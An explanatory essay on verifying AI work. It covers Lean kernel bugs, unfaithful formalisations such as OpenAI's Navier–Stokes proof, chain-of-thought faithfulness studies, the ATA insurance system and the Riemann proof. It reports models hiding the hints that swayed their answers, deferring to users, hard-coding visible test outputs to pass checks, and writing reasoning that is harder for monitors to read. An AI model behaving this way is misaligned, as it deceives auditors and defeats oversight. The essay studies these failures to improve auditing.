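How much a second kernel helps depends on why the kernels fail. If each of two kernels wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will accept only about one bad proof in a million. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker, who searches for a proof that gets past both kernels. The Collatz "disproof" did this by combining two unrelated bugs. Kernels may also share mistakes because they share parts of their design. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because that part of its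 design was copied from the official one.

The record from 2026 still favours de Moura. An up-to-date copy of nanoda rejects the Collatz "disproof" and both attacks that an OpenAI agent built on the stored-answers fault. The overflowing counter can't affect kernels that don't use Lean's runtime. Nanoda accepted one of the September proofs of False, but the developers believe that lean4lean would have rejected it. So in each of these four cases at least one current checker was probably immune, though not always the same one. That is somewhat more reassuring for people who run several checkers and keep them all up to date than for people who run only one.

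### Whether the statement is the one people meant

Ten perfect kernels would still all check the same statement. If that statement is wrong, they will all be wrong together.

Under the ward's dosing rule, a 20 kg child may have 1,200 mg in a day. Suppose that whoever formalises the rule writes "per dose" instead of "per day":

for every weight *w* and every single dose *x*, if the assistant approves *x*, then *x* ≤ 60 × *w*.

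A doctor orders 1,000 mg four times a day for a child whose daily limit is 1,200 mg. The assistant's rule checks each dose against the daily limit when it should check the sum of the day's doses, so every dose passes and the child receives 4,000 mg, more than three times the limit. An engineer can prove that the assistant always obeys this rule, and every kernel will rightly accept the proof.

Even the corrected version depends on what "day" means. If it means a calendar day, the assistant may approve 1,200 mg at 11 pm and another 1,200 mg at 1 am, which is 2,400 mg in two hours. If it means any period of 24 hours, the second dose has to wait. Whoever writes the formal rule has to choose one meaning, even though the English wording doesn't show which was intended.

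Some mistakes come from the conventions of the formal language. On paper, "*d* ≤ 60 × *w*" and "*d* ÷ *w* ≤ 60" are the same rule, but they differ in Lean when *w* is 0, because Lean defines division by zero as zero. If a nurse hasn't entered the child's weight and the computer stores it as 0, the first version rejects every dose, while the second approves any dose. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar example from pure mathematics. A text defines a number as the smallest member of a set that turns out to be empty, so no such number exists. Lean's standard function returns 0 for the smallest member of an empty set, so Lean accepts the flawed translation without reporting an error.

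It is hard to estimate how often AI systems make such mistakes when they translate real texts, but one large attempt went badly. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta announced in the spring of 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but a reader, Jack McCarthy, couldn't find any without a fatal error. Another reader said that the statements Meta had proved from the algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Lean's mathematical library. Meta's team had tried to check whether the translations were faithful, but left most of the checking to other AI systems.

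A better precaution is to test a formal rule on cases with known answers. A test case with four doses of 1,000 mg in a single day would have exposed the "per dose" mistake. Another is for two people to formalise the same rule separately, then use a solver to check whether any order satisfies one version but not the other. Neither method proves that the rule is right, since both rely on somebody's idea of what the rule is for. But a specification is usually far shorter than the system it governs, so people can examine it closely.

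### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow that obeys them can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that a breakdown is possible. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a formalisation in Lean. Its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and a separate model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

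Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the corresponding parts of the Lean code, and found that the code is not a faithful translation. Their simplest example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, an intermediate result. For a smooth function *F* on a two-dimensional surface, the lemma concerns the solution of a certain equation with *F* on one side, written *N*⁻¹*F*. It limits the size of the solution and its first *m* derivatives in terms of the size of *F* and its derivatives:

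- Paper: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *C*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖*N*⁻¹*F*‖ₘ ≤ *K*ₘ ‖*F*‖ₘ₊₅

The subscript on each pair of bars is the highest order of derivative included in the size, and *C*ₘ and *K*ₘ are constants that don't depend on *F*. The estimate claimed in the paper requires control of only four more derivatives of *F* than of the solution. The estimate proved in Lean requires five, so it is weaker.

The two versions differ in how they add up the waves that make up *F*. Each extra derivative of *F* that one controls shrinks the contribution of a wave of frequency *k* by roughly another factor of 1 + |*k*|, and solving the equation can lose one such factor. The paper uses four extra derivatives and loses one, which leaves terms of size (1 + |*k*|)⁻³, and these have a finite sum in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses a series with the power −4, so it needs a fifth extra derivative, which makes its estimate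 weaker. That estimate was evidently strong enough for the Lean proof, since the kernel accepted the final theorem. The paper's estimate may also be true, but this part of the Lean code doesn't establish it.

In a second example, about the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow, Bastounis and colleagues found a different bound and a different argument for it. They checked these passages by hand and asked GPT-6 Astra, which found the same discrepancies. However, their questions had told it what they suspected. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice the problem.

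An AI system's Lean proof can depart from the written argument it is meant to formalise, because the model revises the proof until the kernel accepts it and nothing in that process rewards it for keeping to the argument. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with a deliberately bad proof. They gave GPT-6 Astra the true claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with an argument that wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². At *x* = 0, the original expression equals 1, but this product equals −1. When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think that the bad argument had passed.

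Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. But they say the code gives no assurance about the written proof, which therefore needs the same peer review as any other. OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the company says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is plausible, and it is an adequate answer for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. It is little help to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6, or to an auditor who reads an assistant's English explanation and assumes that the kernel has checked it.

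In the theoretical part of the study, Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. They also prove that this problem is harder than the halting problem, the classic example of a question that no program can settle in every case. But the result relies on definitions whose meaning depends on whether certain equations have solutions, and a dosing rule contains no such definitions. Results about the worst case don't show that a particular rule is hard to translate. The Meta textbooks are better evidence of how often translations fail in practice.

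Mathematicians have also questioned whether OpenAI proved the theorem that matters. In its result, a smooth external force pushes on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, but Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, calls it a controversial loophole. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* that the case without an external force, which interests mathematicians more, is still open. If the theorem is the wrong one, the fault lies with the people who worded the problem in 2000, and formalising the proof could not have fixed it.

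Formal checking is still worthwhile. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts on 6 October and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The error invalidated a central argument and a construction that two other manuscripts relied on. OpenAI had warned that not every result had a Lean formalisation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. A kernel catches this kind of mistake, at least when the Lean proof follows the written one, but if a model had corrected the sign only in its Lean code, the error would have remained in the manuscript.

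### Proofs and running machines

Computer scientists debated the value of such proofs long before AI could write them. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a proof alone doesn't make mathematicians confident in a theorem. Confidence grows because other people read the proof, explain it to colleagues, use the result in their own work and find the mistakes. The three thought program verification couldn't produce the confidence its supporters promised, because proofs that programs are correct are so long and boring that almost nobody reads them.

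A small kernel resolves much of this objection, because it can check steps that no person would have the patience to read. People still have to examine the statement and the trusted base, and that work is very much like the social process De Millo and colleagues described. Kumar published his "disproof", Gopinathan simplified it, and Joachim Breitner reviewed the repair and suggested improvements. Lean's kernel deserves more confidence after this scrutiny than it would if nobody had tried to break it.

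The philosopher James Fetzer made a deeper objection in 1988. An algorithm is an abstract object, so we can prove things about it as we can about numbers, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. Only experience can show whether the machine does what the program prescribes, because that is a question about causes. Fetzer concluded that nobody can prove how a physical machine will behave. Many people who worked on verification reacted angrily, in part because they thought nobody serious had ever claimed otherwise.

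Fetzer was right about the logic. A proof about the dosing assistant has the form "if the computer and the cabinet behave as described, no child gets more than the limit", and it can't rule out a latch that sticks open. How much this matters in practice depends on how often those assumptions fail. The September bug that needed 18 GB of free memory was in the program meant to apply the rules of Lean's logic, not in the rules themselves.

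In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for such failures in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and must keep them consistent. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. The verified parts relied on assumptions about how this code behaved. Three other bugs were in the specifications and two were in the verification tools.

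A recent test of software that AI agents wrote and proved correct had a similar result. Ten autonomous agents built lean-zip, a file-compression program, and Lean proofs about it. *log who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The attempt found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One let an attacker stop the program from working, because nobody had specified how it should handle that kind of input. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs assumed was correct.

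Two such studies give testers a good idea of where to look for bugs, though they can't show that bugs never occur in the verified code itself. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that focused on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. Testers of the dosing assistant would likewise skip the proven arithmetic and test how the program reads the scale, what it does when a weight is missing, and whether the cabinet dispenses the requested dose.

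## Whether the recorded reasoning is what produced the decision

A proof checker can confirm that each line of a dosing trace follows from the lines before it, but not that the assistant used those lines to decide. A gate can enforce the dose limit either way. But a junior doctor who asks why the assistant refused her order needs a record of the reasoning that actually led to the decision, and so does a hospital that wants to predict how the assistant will handle the next order. Language models often don't provide such a record unless developers train or build them to.

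### Valid traces and faithful traces

A trace is valid if its conclusion follows from its steps, and faithful if it reflects the computation behind the decision. Suppose the assistant has learned to approve anything a senior consultant orders. She orders 1,000 mg for the 20 kg child, and the assistant writes the usual five lines and approves the order. Every line is correct, so the trace is valid. But it isn't faithful, because the assistant would also have approved 1,300 mg from her, and the five lines give a reader no reason to expect that.

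A trace can be a poor argument and still accurately describe why the model gave its answer. Hase and Potts (2026) give an example in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They asked gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, whether a woman had done wrong by eating a doughnut that her husband was saving for the morning. The question ended with the user's own view that the answer was no. The model answered no, and its trace didn't present that view as a reason. After Hase and Potts trained the model to write more faithful traces, it wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but that it would go along with the user. Then it answered no again. The user's opinion has no bearing on whether the act was wrong, but it did change the model's answer, which is yes when the opinion is left out.

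An auditor would learn more from the bad argument about the doughnut than from the good one about the dose.

### Following the information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines faithfulness by how information travels from the prompt (*P*) to the answer (*A*). In faithful reasoning, whatever in the prompt affects the answer does so through the chain of thought (*C*), so the route is *P* → *C* → *A*. In unfaithful reasoning there is also a direct route, *P* → *A*. The consultant's name is part of the prompt and affects the approval by this direct route, without passing through the five lines.

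Jia and colleagues derive three conditions from this picture. One is sufficiency, which a trace meets if someone who sees only the trace can predict the answer. They measure this by the entropy *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the trace is known. If a trace leaves approval and refusal equally likely, the entropy is one bit. If it makes one of them 90% likely, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if it makes one certain, the entropy is zero. They use a second language model as the reader to test whether the trace would inform an outsider.

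Completeness means that once the trace *C* is known, the prompt *P* adds almost no information about the answer *A*. In symbols, *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, where *I* is how much knowing *P* would further reduce uncertainty about *A*. To estimate this, Jia and colleagues block the model's access to the prompt while it produces the answer, and compare the resulting probabilities with the usual ones. A large change suggests that the model was using information from the prompt that is not in the trace.

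The third condition, necessity, is that changing the trace would change the answer. Establishing this requires altering a trace and observing the effect, so reading finished traces is not enough. As an approximation, Jia and colleagues hide the trace, rather than the prompt, from the model and again compare the probabilities.

They also measure completeness and necessity a second way, by calculating how strongly a tiny change in the network's representation of each word would affect the answer. The model is probably taking a shortcut if words in the prompt account for most of the total sensitivity, while the answer probably depends on the trace if words in the trace do.

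Jia and colleagues tried these measures on two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. According to a panel of four other language models, Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. The hiding test for necessity ranked the models in the opposite order, and the one for completeness became unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer. Since chance alone would rank two models correctly half the time, these results only modestly support the entropy and sensitivity measures.

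Even if sufficiency, completeness and necessity could be measured perfectly, a trace could meet all three criteria and still omit the real reason for a decision. Imagine that the junior doctor's rank leads the assistant to write down an invented worry about a drug interaction, conclude "refuse", and then refuse. The trace determines the answer, so it is sufficient. It is also complete, because *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) can never exceed *H*(*A* | *C*), and the trace leaves no uncertainty about the answer for the prompt to reduce. If the final answer copies the trace's conclusion, the trace is necessary too. The prompt then affects the answer only through the trace, yet the trace doesn't mention her rank. To catch this kind of omission, a tester has to know the real reason and look for it in the trace.

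### Searching the trace for a hint

A tester can plant a reason for a model's answer in the prompt, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, or worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. These features systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In the same year Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' reasoning traces, inserted mistakes into them or reworded them, and found that the effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

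In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to newer models trained to reason at length before answering. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones. Training that rewarded only correct outcomes improved the rates a little, then stopped helping. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

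Young then ran a larger version with 12 models whose weights are public, from nine model families. The 498 multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The procedure for each model, question and hint was as follows:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
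3. If the new answer differs from the first and matches the hint, Young counts the hint as having influenced the model.
4. For those cases only, a judge reads the trace and decides whether the model relied on the hint openly.

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size, measured by the number of weights used per word, explained only about 7% of the variation between models. Two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

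Young also used a second judging method, which first searched the trace for keywords and then sent the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. The two methods often disagreed:

| The hint states that … | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| the model chose this option before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| an expert believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
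| hidden data about the question list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| the automated grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| someone obtained it from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, models' traces disclosed hints least often when the hints applied social pressure and most often when they involved breaking rules. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads traces to catch cheating, but worrying in the junior doctor's case, because deferring to rank is much more like following the expert's opinion than like using a stolen answer key.

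Readers are also more likely to find an acknowledgement in the trace than in the final answer. A keyword search found one in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A hospital that stores only the assistant's final messages would lose most of the acknowledgements, even if the model usually writes them in its traces.

### Why the rates vary

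DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen's experiment and 74.8% in Young's. Young offers three likely reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model's host may have updated it in the meantime, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The keyword search is broader still, because it accepts any trace that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", even if the model then invents other grounds for the professor's answer. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles. A single percentage therefore describes how often a certain judge found a certain kind of influence in traces for a certain kind of task, not how faithful the model is overall.

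Other tests measure whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used early answering, a method from Lanham's study. The model solves a problem with written reasoning, then answers it again without any. If the two answers match, the test classes the reasoning as unfaithful because the model didn't need it. On 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 scored 54% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27%. But a model that can multiply 60 by 20 in a single step isn't misleading anyone when it writes the multiplication out. Claude's score also rose to 89% when Mehta collected five solutions per problem instead of one. All the solutions came from the same model in the same way, so the average should hardly have changed, and the rise may be a fault in the measurement.

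Defenders of written reasoning reply that these experiments use tasks for which the model doesn't need a trace. Copying an answer from a hint takes no reasoning, so the hint can influence the answer without appearing in the text. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when a task is too hard to do without written steps, the trace is part of the computation, and models struggle to hide what they are doing from someone who reads it. The attack on Hugging Face fits this argument, since it was long and complicated and an agent wrote about it openly in its trace.

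This reply works well when the worry is about elaborate plans. It helps much less with a dosing assistant, which could approve or refuse an order in one step and write the five lines only because someone asked for them. Many decisions that people want to audit, such as loans, benefits and insurance claims, may be equally easy for a model. As models improve, they will probably be able to do harder tasks without writing anything down. Even a trace that the model needs may not mean what it appears to mean, since Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt have shown that language models can encode information in ordinary-looking reasoning.

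### Training models to write faithful traces

Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt many problems and adjust its weights to favour the attempts that earned a reward. If the reward depends only on the answer, an answer reached by bypassing the trace earns as much as one reached through it. Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same and tried four ways of changing how the weights adjust. In one, the model can't look back at the prompt from the answer while the training program calculates the adjustment. In another, called CoT Gradient, only the words of the trace contribute directly to the adjustment.

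In Jia and colleagues' first experiment, a small model did arithmetic problems that each came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. After ordinary training, the model followed the guess even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. All four altered training methods made mentions much more common. Jia and colleagues counted a mention whenever the guessed number appeared in the trace. This probably makes the results look better than they are, because a trace that ends at that number counts even if it never refers to the guess. They also changed the number in either the prompt or the trace to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the answer increasingly depended on the prompt. With most of the altered methods, the trace mattered at least as much as the prompt.

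In the second experiment, the models had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests that they could see. All of them learned to simply list the expected output for each visible test. They passed nearly all of those tests, but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described normal debugging and almost never showed the list. Three of the four altered methods, including CoT Gradient, made the list appear in the trace much more often, which let a reader see the cheating but didn't reduce it.

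The third experiment is the most encouraging because the training contained no hints. Jia and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on ordinary mathematics, then tested it with misleading hints. CoT Gradient did not make the model less likely to follow the hints, and accuracy without hints was the same as after ordinary training. But as ordinary training went on, the model became less and less likely to mention the hints it followed, and this decline did not occur with CoT Gradient.

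None of these models had more than 12 billion weights. The results also call for caution because hiding the prompt from the answer blocks only the direct route between them. The network processed every word of the trace with access to the prompt, so its internal numbers for those words can carry information that the words don't express.

Hase and Potts rewarded the trace itself. They gave a second model, the simulator, a question with a hint, along with the first model's trace and answer, and had it predict what the first model would answer without the hint. A trace passed if it led the simulator to the correct prediction. The doughnut trace after training passes, since a reader can tell from it that the answer would have been yes without the hint. When a trace failed, the model rewrote it to state the hint's influence and trained on the rewritten version. A trace that wrongly attributed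 the answer to the hint also failed, so the model couldn't succeed by attributing every answer to a hint.

On one set of logic questions, the training raised the simulator's detection rate for hint-driven answers from 12% to 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. It usually lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. Hase and Potts also tried asking models for faithful reasoning, and even describing the test to them, but training worked far better. Larger models weren't more faithful before training, but they gained more from it.

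The gains were mostly confined to hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts use a score that combines the hint-driven answers caught with the false alarms avoided. It rose from 34% to 72% for hints that supported an option, but only from 53% to 57% for hints that an option was wrong. They also tested whether a trace helped the simulator predict answers to related questions without hints, such as one about the least likely outcome instead of the most likely. Training on such questions improved predictions by only about two points, and training on hints didn't improve them. This is a serious limitation because an auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of influence to look for.

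It also illustrates a point about language models in general that Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make in *Position*. Some faults appear only when someone compares answers to related questions. One approval for the consultant looks fine on its own, and the problem appears when a tester submits the same order under a junior doctor's name.

### Comparing the trace with internal states

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for signs of unfaithfulness that aren't in the text. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to produce later. They applied it at many layers of the network and at five stages of each reasoning trace, and compared faithful with unfaithful traces for the same question. Words such as "text",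 "provided" and "assess" were more prominent in the internal states for faithful traces. They then used a simple classifier to judge from these patterns whether new traces were faithful.

Across five collections of labelled traces, the classifier's balanced accuracy averaged about 74%. This is the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing would score 50%. The best competing method for each of the two networks scored about 65%, and small language models that only read the text did little better than guessing. But 74% is too low to settle whether a particular trace is faithful. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the classifier is right 75% of the time on both kinds. It will catch 75 of the unfaithful traces and wrongly flag 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flagged traces will be faithful.

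Wang and colleagues also fed finished traces to two small networks and read those networks' internal states, mostly without examining the models that had written the traces. The classifier may therefore have learned how another network represents unfaithful writing, rather than what happens inside a model as it writes. That could still be useful for screening, but it doesn't compare a trace with the computation that produced it.

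### Making the trace the computation

Developers can build systems whose recorded steps produce the decision, instead of training a model to report its reasoning accurately. Peer and Stabinger (2025) did this for insurance claims in *ATA* (Autonomous Trustworthy Agents). A language model turns text into logic, and a symbolic engine decides whether the policy covers the claim.

The first stage happens once for each insurance policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, reads the terms and conditions, which run to between 20 and 50 pages, and translates them into formal rules. It lists the relevant kinds of things, such as persons or cars, and the conditions that can hold for them, such as "*x* is sick" or "*x* is a relative of *y*". Each condition comes with the contract's own definition, because a contract may decide, for instance, that cousins don't count as relatives. Every rule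 then has the same form:

for all *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ: if *C*₁ or … or *C*ₖ holds, then *G*.

Each *C* is a combination of conditions, and *G* is a conclusion such as "*x*₁ is covered". A person can compare these rules with the contract and correct them before the system handles any claims.

The second stage happens for each claim:

1. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode switched off, finds the people and things that the claim mentions.
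2. It checks the claim for each condition separately and writes down the facts. "Alice is the sister of Bob" becomes is_sister(ALICE, BOB).
3. A solver called Z3 takes the rules, the facts and the assumption that Alice is not covered, and checks whether they can all be true together.
4. If they can't, the policy must cover her, and Z3 returns the rules and facts that prove it. If they can, the system refuses the claim, and Z3 returns an example of a situation that fits all the rules and facts but in which she isn't covered.

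Only the rules and facts can affect the solver's decision, so nothing outside the record can influence it. The insurer can also send a case to a person whenever the proof uses a sensitive condition, such as a serious injury.

Peer and Stabinger compared the system with the same small language model working alone, with and without its reasoning mode. The figures are the percentages of claims decided correctly, with no human corrections to the rules:

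| | Travel (130 claims) | Electronics (240 claims) | Dental (230 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without reasoning | 51.0 | 60.7 | 76.1 |
| Language model with reasoning | 65.9 | 73.1 | 91.5 |
| ATA | 72.9 | 74.0 | 88.6 |

ATA was clearly ahead on travel claims, about level on electronics and slightly behind on dental claims. But the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, used alone, scored higher than ATA on travel claims, at 76.5%.

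Peer and Stabinger then corrected the travel rules by hand, comparing each clause of the contract with its translation without looking at the test claims. Adding missing clauses, adding missing conditions and clarifying ambiguous definitions each improved accuracy by between four and five points, raising it from 72.9% to 87.2% in total. GPT-5 alone scored 68.8%, but it worked from the original contract without these additions and clarifications, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The system's designers, rather than insurance staff, made the corrections, and they corrected only the travel policy. The data are private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

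Before the corrections, more than a quarter of the solver's decisions were wrong, although it had proper logical grounds for every one. With corrected rules, about one in eight was still wrong. If the solver works properly, these errors must come from the rules, the facts or the answers that Peer and Stabinger treated as correct.

In the encoding step, a language model reads the claim and extracts the facts, so this step has the same problem that the system was supposed to solve. Suppose a customer writes that she cancelled her trip because her cousin, "practically my brother", fell ill. If the model records a brother, Z3 will correctly deduce from that fact that the policy covers her, although the contract excludes cousins. If the model misses the illness, the system will refuse even a valid claim, because it can't prove coverage without that fact. Peer and Stabinger point out that each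 fact can carry a link to its origin, so a reviewer can compare the fact with the original text. But the record doesn't show why the model read the text as it did. If the customer's name or way of writing influenced the reading, only the resulting fact would appear in the proof. Peer and Stabinger warn that the design doesn't solve this problem of bias.

Peer and Stabinger also call the system immune to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside the input. Such an attack can't add rules or alter the solver's logic, but they concede that it might change the facts, and a dishonest customer may need only one false fact to get paid.

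Still, ATA's design makes the problem smaller. An auditor of an ordinary language model has to question the whole path from the claim to the decision, whereas an auditor of ATA only has to check whether a short list of facts matches a short text, which a person can often do by reading both. The approach works only where someone can write the rules down. Young similarly points out that an earlier system, which translated questions into program code, doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into symbols.

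### Reasoning without words

Developers can't assume that future models will write traces as readable as today's. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect by reading it.

Some models may not write their reasoning at all. An ordinary language model has to put each intermediate result into words before it can use it in the next step of its trace. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues described a method called Coconut, in which the model instead takes its last internal state, a long list of numbers, as its next input. It can repeat this several times before it writes anything. The method is appealing because such a list can hold much more information than a single word.

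A hint experiment on these hidden steps would have no text to search. Auditors would have to interpret the numbers, and the classifier by Wang and colleagues shows how uncertain that is even when a written trace accompanies them. A design like ATA could still use such a model to encode claims, since the rules, the facts and the proof would remain on record. But if the model recorded a brother where the customer had written "cousin", a reviewer would have no written reasoning to explain the error.

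## Whether auditors can use the record

An auditor may want to confirm that a record is valid, to understand it, or to predict from it what the system will do next. With the five-line dosing trace, a pharmacist can do all three in a minute. She checks that 60 × 20 is 1,200, sees that the assistant compared the order with a weight-based limit, and predicts that it would refuse 1,300 mg for the same child. With longer records, an auditor may be able to do only some of these. In November 2026, for example, mathematicians received a proof that computers could confirm within a day but nobody could read.

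### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

According to the Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The function is closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a traditional proof, which would have been far too long for anyone to check.

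The next day, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes the checks behind this. Dozens of people recompiled the code without finding an error. The theorem matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so Alpöge hadn't proved an easier statement by mistake. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent checkers, nanoda and con-leche, also accepted the proof.

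Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof can be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. That happened with the Collatz "disproof" in July, but it is much less likely here because more checkers accepted this proof, including current versions. Claude also later rewrote the whole proof, and a trick that relied on an obscure bug might well not have survived the rewriting.

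People have been much slower to understand the proof. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand every argument in it. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the proof's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of it, and that the rest builds the mathematical tools for that argument. They tried to delete everything the main theorems didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8% of the code, and they never got the trimmed version to compile.

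On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, and ITHome reports a warning in the project's own notes that no mathematician has read the result from beginning to end. This suggests that a proof can be shortened before people understand it, although Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* argues that people have to understand it first.

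People have since tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* mentions a 15-step outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, and two longer accounts of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI systems did much of the work on the longer accounts, and at the end of November nobody had independently reviewed them in full. Rubinstein's own 265-page draft still had gaps, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The same article reports that Alpöge was joking when he said a written version would take more than 250,000 pages, a figure many outlets had repeated.

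The shortest account so far is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of Berkeley published on 2 December. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) summarises the argument:

1. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain prime numbers and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on).
2. She considers an upper limit on the average of these samples, which may grow no faster than about *T*^(2+ε) for every positive ε, where *T* measures how far the sampling goes.
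3. If the zeta function had even one non-trivial zero off the line, the sum would swing upwards far enough to break this limit.
4. So if the limit holds, the Riemann hypothesis is true.

Holtz leaves the hardest part, proving that the limit holds, to the Lean proof. A mathematician who reads her note can understand why the limit is enough, but has to rely on Lean's kernel to check that it holds. Auditors of AI systems could work similarly, with people reading a short argument at the top and a machine checking the millions of lines beneath it. This works only if somebody can write the short argument. To write hers, Holtz could draw on earlier work by Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein, and she had help from ChatGPT.

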